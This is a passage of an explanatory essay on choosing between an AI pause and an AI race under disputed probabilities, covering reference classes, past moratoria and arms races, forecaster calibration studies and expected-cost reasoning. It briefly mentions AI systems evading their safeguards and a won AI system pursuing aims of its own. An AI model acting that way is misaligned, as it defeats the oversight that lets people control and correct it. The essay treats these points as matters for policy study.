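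The same formula can give a forecast from 2026. The count could begin in 1956, or in 2012, when a neural network won an image recognition contest and set off the current wave of research. The table gives the chance of AGI within ten years.

| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 (70 failed years) | Counting from 2012 (14 failed years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
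| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1/2 | 12% | 40% |

The record of failures provides some evidence about whether to believe the 2.6% or the 40%, but it can't settle the question. Someone who began in 2012 with a first-year chance of 1/2 would have given 14 failures in a row a probability of 1/15, or about 7%. Someone who began in 1956 with 1/300 would have given the same 14 years of failure a probability of 96%. So the record favors 1956 and 1/300 by about 14 to 1. But a first-year chance of one in a million would fit the record even better, and the view that AGI is impossible fits it best. The most pessimistic model always fits best when every trial has failed, so a forecaster who relied on fit alone would always predict failure.

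She must therefore decide how plausible each model was before she looked at the record. If she considered these two equally plausible in 2012, she should now put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 5%. If she had considered the 2012 model ten times as plausible, she should put it at about 18%. Davidson objects that a first-year chance of 1/2 is far too high. This is a good reason to reject the 40%, but it comes from general knowledge about research, not from AI's record. Choosing a starting year also requires judging whether research in the 1960s was an attempt at the same thing. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, thought it made no sense even to speak of a "first trial".

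Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers were to AGI, which he noted some people consider the most important evidence. That omission makes his model mainly of historical interest in 2026. It is also no longer clear that every year so far counts as a failure to develop AGI. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. OpenAI defines the term as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas Davidson required AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

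Even an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive would not show whether it would be safer after a pause. To judge that, one would want to know what happened when people paused or raced in the past.

### What happened after past pauses

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that the experiments would create bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments. No known epidemic followed, and regulators relaxed the rules over the next several years as the work proved less dangerous than feared.

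Supporters of an AI pause can point out that scientists stopped voluntarily, agreed on precautions and then developed a valuable technology. But the field was small, most of its money came from public funders that could enforce the rules, and no company had billions of dollars at stake. Biologists also already knew how to contain microbes in a laboratory. The moratorium may not have prevented any harm, since the experiments might have been safe anyway.

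Pauses between military rivals have a mixed record. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month set off the largest bomb in history. Critics of an AI pause fear a similar outcome, in which some developers ignore the pause and others use it to prepare for a sudden advance. In 1963, the same three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. They largely kept to it, although France and China continued to test above ground for years.

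In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it while each side's inspectors watched. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An analyst sorting treaties into kept and broken would have listed it as kept in 1991, but probably as broken in 2019. The Soviet Union also joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous program to make them.

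None of these pauses ended in a global catastrophe, whether countries kept them or not, so the frequency of catastrophe doesn't show whether pausing made the world safer. The cases are more informative about how rivals behave. They suggest that countries are more likely to keep an agreement when they can check on each other, though there are too few treaties to estimate a reliable percentage. Inspectors can count missiles, and instruments can detect large explosions from far away. A government would have to find out, among other things, whether inspectors could monitor AI training as well.

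The AI laboratories' own pauses in 2026 are the closest precedents for an AI pause. They show that a company can stop some of its work after an accident. But they were short, each company set its own terms, and rivals went on working. OpenAI partially paused in the summer and still released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, in early September. If Lifland is right that a six-week delay at Anthropic postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, a year without catastrophe after such pauses would be almost no evidence about the effects of a pause that lasted for years.

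### What happened in past races

The United States began its atomic bomb project because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, evidence from Europe showed that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. The American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The two countries then built tens of thousands of warheads and came close to war over Cuba in 1962, but they never fought a nuclear war.

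The probability from this history depends on how one counts. If the contest is a single race that ended without catastrophe, the rule for Keynes's box gives the next race a 1/3 chance of catastrophe. If the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki counts as a catastrophe, the chance is 2/3. If one instead counts the 77 years since 1949, in which two rivals had nuclear weapons and neither used them, the chance that one will be used in the next ten years is about 11%. All three figures come from the same events, and nobody should adopt any of them, because the rule has the fault Davidson found. The record is also biased toward good outcomes, because nobody would have survived to record a race that killed everyone.

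In a nuclear race, each country mainly feared its rival's weapons and the accidental use of its own. A country that won an AI race might lose control of the system it had won with, because that system, unlike a warhead, could pursue aims of its own. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials that are hard to make and fairly easy to track, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it.

The race to the moon shows that haste can cause accidents and that a country can pause and still win. A fire killed three American astronauts during a test in January 1967, and a Soviet cosmonaut died that April when his parachute failed. Each country then went about a year and a half without sending anyone into space, and the United States still landed on the moon in July 1969. But both sides paused at about the same time because of their own accidents, so neither gained much from the other's delay. The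 loser also risked nothing worse than a loss of prestige.

*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* uses military history to argue that no country can be confident of winning. New weapons, such as tanks and poison gas in the First World War or small drones in recent wars, have often performed unexpectedly. A leader in AI might therefore gain little from its technical advantage in a conflict. If its advantage did seem decisive, a rival that expected to lose might take extreme measures, possibly including a nuclear attack. Both possibilities weaken the case for racing. However, the paper gives no frequencies, and a government that doubted it could win might still think it would be worse off if it stopped alone.

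### How much danger, and from which option?

Most of the published disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would die out by 2100. When the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

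People who disagree this much about the danger can still agree about a pause. If a pause would multiply the risk of catastrophe in a race by 0.7, pausing is safer than racing, however high that risk is. Racing is safer if the factor is 1.3.

| Risk in a race | Risk after a pause, if it multiplies the risk by 0.7 | Risk after a pause, if it multiplies the risk by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
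| 10% | 7% | 13% |
| 40% | 28% | 52% |

A government that only wanted to avoid catastrophe would make the same choice in every row of a column. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies may arrive at a probability of 1%, and someone who compares it with a rival species at 40%, but their disagreement reverses the choice only if it also changes the factor. Most reference classes for AI are about the first column of the table and provide no value for the factor. Only the few past pauses and races could do that.

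The level of danger matters once a pause has drawbacks. A government might accept those drawbacks only if a pause reduced the risk by at least one percentage point. If a pause multiplies the risk by 0.7, that government would pause at a risk of 10% or 40%, but not at 1%, where the reduction is only 0.3 points. If the risk is 1 in 15 million, no pause can reduce it by more than that. So a low estimate can show that the benefit of a pause is too small to justify its drawbacks, but it can't show that pausing is the more dangerous option.

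OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Treasury Secretary Bessent appear to disagree about whether a race or a pause is more dangerous. According to Axios, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, while Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". They may disagree partly because they want to avoid different outcomes. Pachocki was writing about systems that laboratories can't reliably control, and Bessent was talking about a rival's victory. They could agree on the probability of each outcome and still choose differently because they disagree about which is worse, which no reference class can settle.

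The reference class problem is worse for estimating the level of danger from AI than for most one-off events, though only in degree. Every presidential election is unique, but analysts have dozens of earlier ones and many polls, and they largely agree on what influences voters. With AI, the proposed classes give probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, the people who propose them disagree about the causes, and some classes measure different outcomes.

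The problem is less severe for choosing between a pause and a race if the pause is specific enough. Much of the disagreement about which is safer is about whether rivals would stop too. People who expect a pause to resemble Asilomar think rivals would stop, while those who compare it to the 1958 nuclear test moratorium are less sure. A government can investigate this directly, and can make rivals more likely to stop by negotiating inspections. If China and the United States both stopped and could verify it, the most common argument that pausing is more dangerous would be much weaker. For a country that stops alone, the past cases give conflicting evidence.

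### Can a causal model replace a reference class?

Yudkowsky proposes reasoning about causes instead. A causal model has an advantage for this choice because it estimates the effect of imposing a pause, while outcome frequencies from past pauses also reflect the problems that led people to pause. The model might include how fast safety research advances, how quickly rivals catch up and how likely an accident is at each level of capability.

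However, someone has to supply those numbers. Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, for example, needs an assumption about how quickly waiting makes it safer. A modeler could estimate that from the history of aviation, computer security or AI safety research, but would have to decide which was most similar. The modeler would therefore still face the reference class problem, but for parts of the model. This is to be expected if, as Hájek argues, the problem arises under almost every interpretation of probability.

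An estimate also depends on the structure chosen for the model. When Donald Trump first ran for president in 2015, Nate Silver divided the Republican nomination into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying these gives 1/64, which he rounded to 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that his estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks the likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, because surviving the early ones is evidence that a candidate is strong enough to survive the later ones. If surviving the first stage had raised the chance at each of the other five to 80%, the estimate would have been about 16%.

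A model of an AI race can fail in the same way. A modeler will get a low probability of catastrophe by assuming that it requires six separate failures, and a high one by assuming that safety requires six separate successes. Hanson and Yudkowsky both reasoned about causes in 2008, but their estimates differed at least tenfold. Hanson used ideas from the study of economic growth, while Yudkowsky used his own theory of intelligence.

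Models still have an advantage over reference classes, because people can test their parts. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, how often AI systems evade their safeguards and how far one country's laboratories lag behind another's, but no experiment can show whether AI is more like farming or the origin of life. Two modelers who disagree can find the part they disagree about and collect evidence on it. The results may not give a trustworthy probability of catastrophe, but they could show whether the case for a pause is getting stronger or weaker relative to the case for a race.

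Yudkowsky trusted this kind of reasoning only for loose conclusions with strongly one-sided support. The claim that more time for safety research reduces the danger, if nothing else changes, probably meets that standard, but the claim that a pause reduces the danger does not, because a pause's effect also depends on what rivals do.

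## Can forecasts of one-off events be tested well enough to guide AI policy?

A government that can't find a suitable reference class for an AI race may still be able to assess its adviser's reliability, using the adviser's past judgments as the reference class. Knight suggested grouping a person's judgments from many different situations, though he thought the resulting assessment would remain largely intuitive. Researchers have since made such assessments numerical, scoring hundreds of thousands of forecasts about unrepeatable political events.

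### Scoring many different questions together

A single forecast reveals little about a forecaster. If she gives a candidate a 70% chance and he loses, she may have judged badly or had bad luck. But suppose she has given 70% to 200 unrelated outcomes, such as a coup, a trade deal and a missile test. If her probabilities are accurate, about 140 of them should have happened. If only 90 did, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. This test works even if each event happens only once, because she has assigned 70% many times.

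A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful, since someone who gives every 50-year-old man the same chance of reaching 61 can be calibrated too. A good forecaster also *discriminates*, meaning she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

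Two common scores reward both qualities. The *Brier score* of a forecast is its squared error, the same measure used in the argument from accuracy. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts score further below 0.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. He was still president then, so the correct answer was no.

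| Stated chance that Assad would lose power | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who is completely certain and wrong even once receives an infinite penalty, which no performance on other questions can offset.

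Both scores are averaged over many questions, so they measure the forecaster's accuracy rather than the probability of any one event. Von Mises could accept such an average, since it describes a long series, and still deny that Assad's fall had a probability. A government that trusts a forecaster because of her record must also decide which of her past forecasts are similar enough to the current question, which is the same problem John Smith has with his doctor and his actuary.

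### Forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies rarely measure the accuracy of their forecasts, partly because analysts seldom state probabilities as numbers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) tested forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit that did use numbers. They collected every forecast in its reports from March 2005 to December 2011. A typical one gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Subject experts then determined what had happened. The main analysis covered 1,514 forecasts that had both a numerical probability and a clear outcome.

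The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew only what share of all these events happened, and gave that share as her answer every time, would have scored 0.240. The difference has two parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The analysts gained 0.182 by distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, and lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration. Their forecasts therefore explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182/0.240). In an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best forecasters explained about 20%. In 94% of cases, the Canadian analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't, and they rarely gave a cautious probability between 40% and 60%.

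Their main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points, mostly because they were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes reduced this gap to 4.2 points by replacing each stated probability f with

f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

The formula turns 75% into about 92%. Its exponent was chosen to fit these same forecasts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. Applying the formula to a different subject would be reckless. It would reduce the adviser's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 1.2% in an AI race, and from 4% to 0.09% after a pause, even though the Canadian record doesn't show whether people who forecast AI catastrophes are underconfident or overconfident.

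Many forecasts were too vague to score. About a fifth of the numerical ones had no clear outcome, and roughly 16% of all forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. The average score worsened to only 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes gave the unclear outcomes intermediate values, and to 0.097 when they treated the vague words as 50%. So the analysts' good results don't depend on leaving these forecasts out.

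The difficulty of the questions is harder to judge. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, whereas many in Tetlock's study looked five years ahead or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, so the analysts were nearly certain and right. Tetlock and Mellers compared this to forecasting in Phoenix, which is easier than in St. Louis because the weather varies less.

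Even in hindsight, we may not know how hard a question was to forecast. Suppose China and Japan get through a tense year without a deadly clash at sea. A forecaster who called a clash very unlikely gets a good score. But if a nervous officer nearly opened fire, a colleague who put the chance of a clash at 40% may have understood the situation better.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) followed up with 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. These used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. Again, the analysts' calibration and discrimination were very good, and they were underconfident. The study also found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. For instance, they were as accurate in their reports' key judgments as elsewhere. That answers part of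 the objection, but it doesn't show how well the analysts would do over longer periods.

### What rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues begin with the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Beforehand, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were good. Giving him the number would have prevented the misunderstanding, but that doesn't show that political forecasters can tell 30% from 40%.

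Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from a forecasting competition that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, five university groups competed for the best Brier score on hundreds of questions like those intelligence analysts face. Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers from the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

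The researchers rounded the forecasts to see how much less accurate they became. With three levels of confidence, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%, the middle of the top third. If a group's average Brier score on a question then rose from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had made the score 25% worse. The table shows the average loss across questions. Superforecasters are the top 2% of participants in each year.

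| Forecasts rounded to | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ranges recommended to US intelligence analysts | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three levels of confidence | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| "Likely" or "unlikely" | 15.0% | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters' percentage losses were so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives a 3% chance to an event that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0009. Rounding her forecast to 25%, the middle of "unlikely", raises the score to 0.0625, which is nearly 70 times as high but still low. The median loss in that row was 142% for superforecasters and 22% for all forecasters.

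Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts consistently made them less accurate, even when the forecasters were untrained, so the precise numbers carried real information. Seven well-chosen ranges still preserved nearly all of the accuracy of everyone except the superforecasters. An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, as did working in a team. Education and mathematical ability made little difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

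The results are less encouraging for very low probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts from 0 to 14% to about 7%, the median logarithmic score for all forecasters improved by 7.5%. Superforecasters' scores got much worse, so their distinctions within this range were informative. Many quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe fall in the same range. If an adviser says 3% rather than 9%, a government should ask whether she has shown that she can tell the two apart.

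These tests are strong evidence against the view that a number for a one-off political event is always an empty guess. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, mention another reply, that every event is unique in some way. But forecasters in the competition made their predictions an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. The competition therefore didn't test Keynes's claim that "we simply do not know" about matters decades away.

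Such tests also don't show that anyone can predict a policy's effect. A government choosing between a pause and a race needs a forecast for each. If it pauses, nobody will find out what would have happened in a race, so it can score at most one of the two forecasts.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using current estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because they think nobody can justify those estimates to a skeptic. They accept that forecasters can be good at predicting politics, and they agree with Scott Alexander that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events.

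They write that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask them for evidence. They consider three ways a forecaster could respond.

She could cite past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, and that estimates this rough are accurate enough for its business. They accept that the choice of reference class is always partly intuitive. But they think extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that the proposed classes provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

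A forecaster could derive a probability from a theory. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes says the chance of catching a burglar on a certain night is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and he knows how many are left. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no comparable theory of AI progress or of how governments will respond to it.

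Or she could offer a personal judgment and ask people to trust her record. Such judgments about AI vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. The wording of a question can change estimates even more. In the survey of college graduates that titotal discusses, asking for "1 in X" odds instead of a percentage cut the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 2% to 1 in 30 million, so at least one of those figures must be badly wrong.

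Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will be extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rules may also push estimates up, because a forecaster loses much more by giving a very low probability to something that happens than by giving one that is slightly too high to something that doesn't.

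That last reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible estimates. Her expected score is best on both measures if she reports the average, about 5%, which is also the number a government should use to calculate its expected losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a democratic government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them. They think the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing powerful AI models openly. A small company that depends on such models could reasonably ask why it should give them up because a forecaster put the risk at 5%. They don't object when companies and other private decision-makers use forecasts.

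This is a good reason to demand an explanation along with a number, but the duty to explain may not apply only to restrictions. A government that lets companies race to develop AI, or pays them to, exposes everyone to whatever danger there is, and it too relies on a controversial belief, that the danger is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restriction as the choice that needs justifying. People who see the race as imposed on them will want the government to justify allowing it as well as restricting it.

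Prob
abilities can also mislead officials who aren't used to them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

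### How many questions would expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record wouldn't show that someone's estimate of a rare disaster is right. An accurate forecaster of elections may know nothing about aliens. She may also exaggerate every small risk without noticeably hurting her score. In an example from titotal, a man who knows little about volcanoes tries to be humble and puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

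In their thought experiment, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their forecasts differ on only one question in 100. How many questions must the two answer before F has a 95% chance of a better average score?

Narayanan and Kapoor say the test would need about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. It needs so many because G's expected disadvantage on an average question is only about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score, which is tiny compared with the effects of luck. The required number of questions grows as 1/0.01⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶ for the Brier score, and Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are these two powers without the constants. Including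 the constants raises the numbers to about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

But the calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so one may score better just by luck. If they answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, so luck on those questions cancels out and only the events with a true probability p below 1% affect the comparison.

For the Brier score, G's expected disadvantage on such an event is (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all questions, this is

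0.01³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

The difference between their scores on a single question has a variance of about 0.01⁴/3, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. Nearly all of this comes from the rare events that do happen, because G then scores better than F. If the average difference follows a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected difference is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The number of questions needed is therefore

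N = 1.645² × (3.3 × 10⁻⁹) / (3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 81,000

For the logarithmic score, the average difference and its variance are both about 0.01²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which gives about 108,000 questions.

The bell curve is only a rough guide here because, among 100,000 questions, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events happen. Modeling the count of these rare events with a Poisson distribution raises the estimates to about 100,000 questions for the Brier score and 140,000 for the logarithmic score. The next table compares these estimates with the numbers from Narayanan and Kapoor's rule and shows the results if G never goes below 10%.

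| G's lowest forecast | Different questions, logarithmic | Different questions, Brier | Same questions, logarithmic | Same questions, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 1 trillion | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 million | 1,400 | 1,000 |

Even 100,000 questions is far more than any tournament asks; Friedman and colleagues had 380. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary tournament wouldn't expose G. But they overstate the problem when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", because an evaluator can choose questions that reveal it.

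For example, the evaluator could ask only about events that F considers less than 1% likely. About 1,000 to 1,400 such questions would be enough. Greater exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but by G's own figures the chance of that was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If she had given each event 10%, 30 questions would have been enough, since 0.9³⁰ is about 4%.

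The calculation also matters less for the probabilities at the center of the AI debate, many of which are well above 1%. Hubinger's is more than 10% and Bengio's is 20%. Researchers can find out with a few dozen questions whether events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen far less often than that. But however many questions she answers, they can't easily find out whether her 10% forecasts on other subjects, such as coups or volcanoes, are a guide to how she judges AI.

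### In defense of the numbers

Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

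Numerical forecasts also show how opinions change. Metaculus began asking on 11 December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Meanwhile, newspaper articles were saying that Russia probably or definitely wouldn't invade. The forecast's Brier score improved steadily from 0.44 to 0.09. This is a favourable example, though, and a fair test would include questions on which Metaculus did badly.

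Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the extinction estimates partly because repeating the 2022 tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman sees this as an advantage, since forecasts should change as people learn more. She is right about changes that follow new evidence, but the survey answers fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million because of how the researchers asked, not because anyone had learned anything about AI.

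Hickman also argues that probabilities help two people find out why they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of extinction risk to 1 in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

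The first person's numbers break the rules of probability. If an attack has a 1% chance, and extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance given an attack, then the chance of both is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate for extinction. To be consistent, her estimate after an attack could be at most 1 in 10,000. Hickman's point still holds after this correction, because the attack still surprises one person much more than the other. The example also supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found the mistake if the first person had only said that she would become "more concerned".

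Hickman thinks such exercises help policymakers mainly by identifying warning signs and scenarios to avoid. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea for regulators in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They want AI developers to describe each step from a hazard to the harm it causes, and to estimate how likely each step is and how the steps depend on one another. Independent experts would check the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a level of risk that society had agreed to tolerate. The nuclear and aviation industries already use such models.

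This would partly provide the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand, because a company facing a restriction could dispute a particular step. Some steps would still rest on expert judgment. Touzet and colleagues recommend checking the experts' calibration, but for steps involving a loss of control, researchers would again have to decide which questions are a relevant test.

A reader named Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, made the strongest objection to its conclusion. He argued that if risk estimates are too unreliable to support restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support confidence that restrictions are needless or would increase the risk. He agreed that policies should suit a range of risk estimates and be useful even if the risk is negligible, but said they should also be useful if the risk is high. He did not conclude that governments should restrict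 AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. This can explain why a government should not impose a pause without better evidence, but it doesn't support the prediction that a pause would make extinction more likely. The prediction concerns a policy's effect on an unprecedented event, so by their own standards it needs a reference class, a theory or a forecaster with a relevant record.

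### How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects. These are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster can build a relevant record. They warn that a milestone may be defined too weakly to matter. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing exams was little evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

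Some forecasts of AI milestones can now be checked. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four tests. The best model at the time solved about 7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual result was 50.3%, which they had not expected until 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, predicting 57% when the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of recognizing images altered to fool AI.

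In early 2022 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded their disagreement about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores that would have earned gold. If we count their forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but both scores are poor, and we can't tell from one question who is the better forecaster. The question was also about mathematics, so it didn't test Yudkowsky's views on whether AI will take over.

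Predictions about work have erred in the other direction. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, AI helps to read many scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. These few cases are not a representative sample, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that test results can improve much faster than AI changes people's jobs.

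Narayanan and Kapoor built their later work on this gap. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, because companies and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. If they are right, there should be a long delay between AI's success on a test and its widespread use in the jobs the test represents, and researchers can measure that delay. They also wanted governments to make gathering evidence about AI a main aim of policy.

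Later that year they wrote a joint article with several forecasters who expect much faster change, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. Both sides agreed that AI would probably soon reach the top scores on most existing tests but might still fail at ordinary tasks. So another record score would do little to show which side is right. It would be more useful to ask questions on which they disagree, such as how soon AI systems will run long research projects without human help. The answers would arrive within years, and would show whose forecasts of AI's abilities deserve more trust. They would be much weaker evidence about whose forecasts of a catastrophe to trust, since someone can accurately predict what AI systems will be able to do and still misjudge whether people will keep control of them.

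## How can one choose between a pause and a race without agreed probabilities?

A government may therefore have to choose between a pause and a race while its advisers still disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are unreliable or unavailable. An invented example shows how the rules differ. On a common scale, a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and a pause is a loss of 2, which covers delayed cures and lost income. A race that ends well involves no loss.

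### Expected value and the break-even point

The *expected cost* of an option works like Savage's expected utility, with costs in place of utilities. If the risk of catastrophe is 12% in a race and 4% after a pause, racing has an expected cost of 0.12 × 100 = 12, and pausing has one of 2 + 0.04 × 100 = 6. On these figures the government should pause. In general, pausing is better if

100 × (risk in a race − risk after a pause) > 2

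So a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If the government's advisers agree that a pause would lower it by 3 to 10 points, pausing is 1 to 8 units better than racing. But if a pause might let a less careful rival take the lead, its effect could range from raising the chance by 1 point to lowering it by 10, so pausing could be anywhere from 3 units worse to 8 units better.

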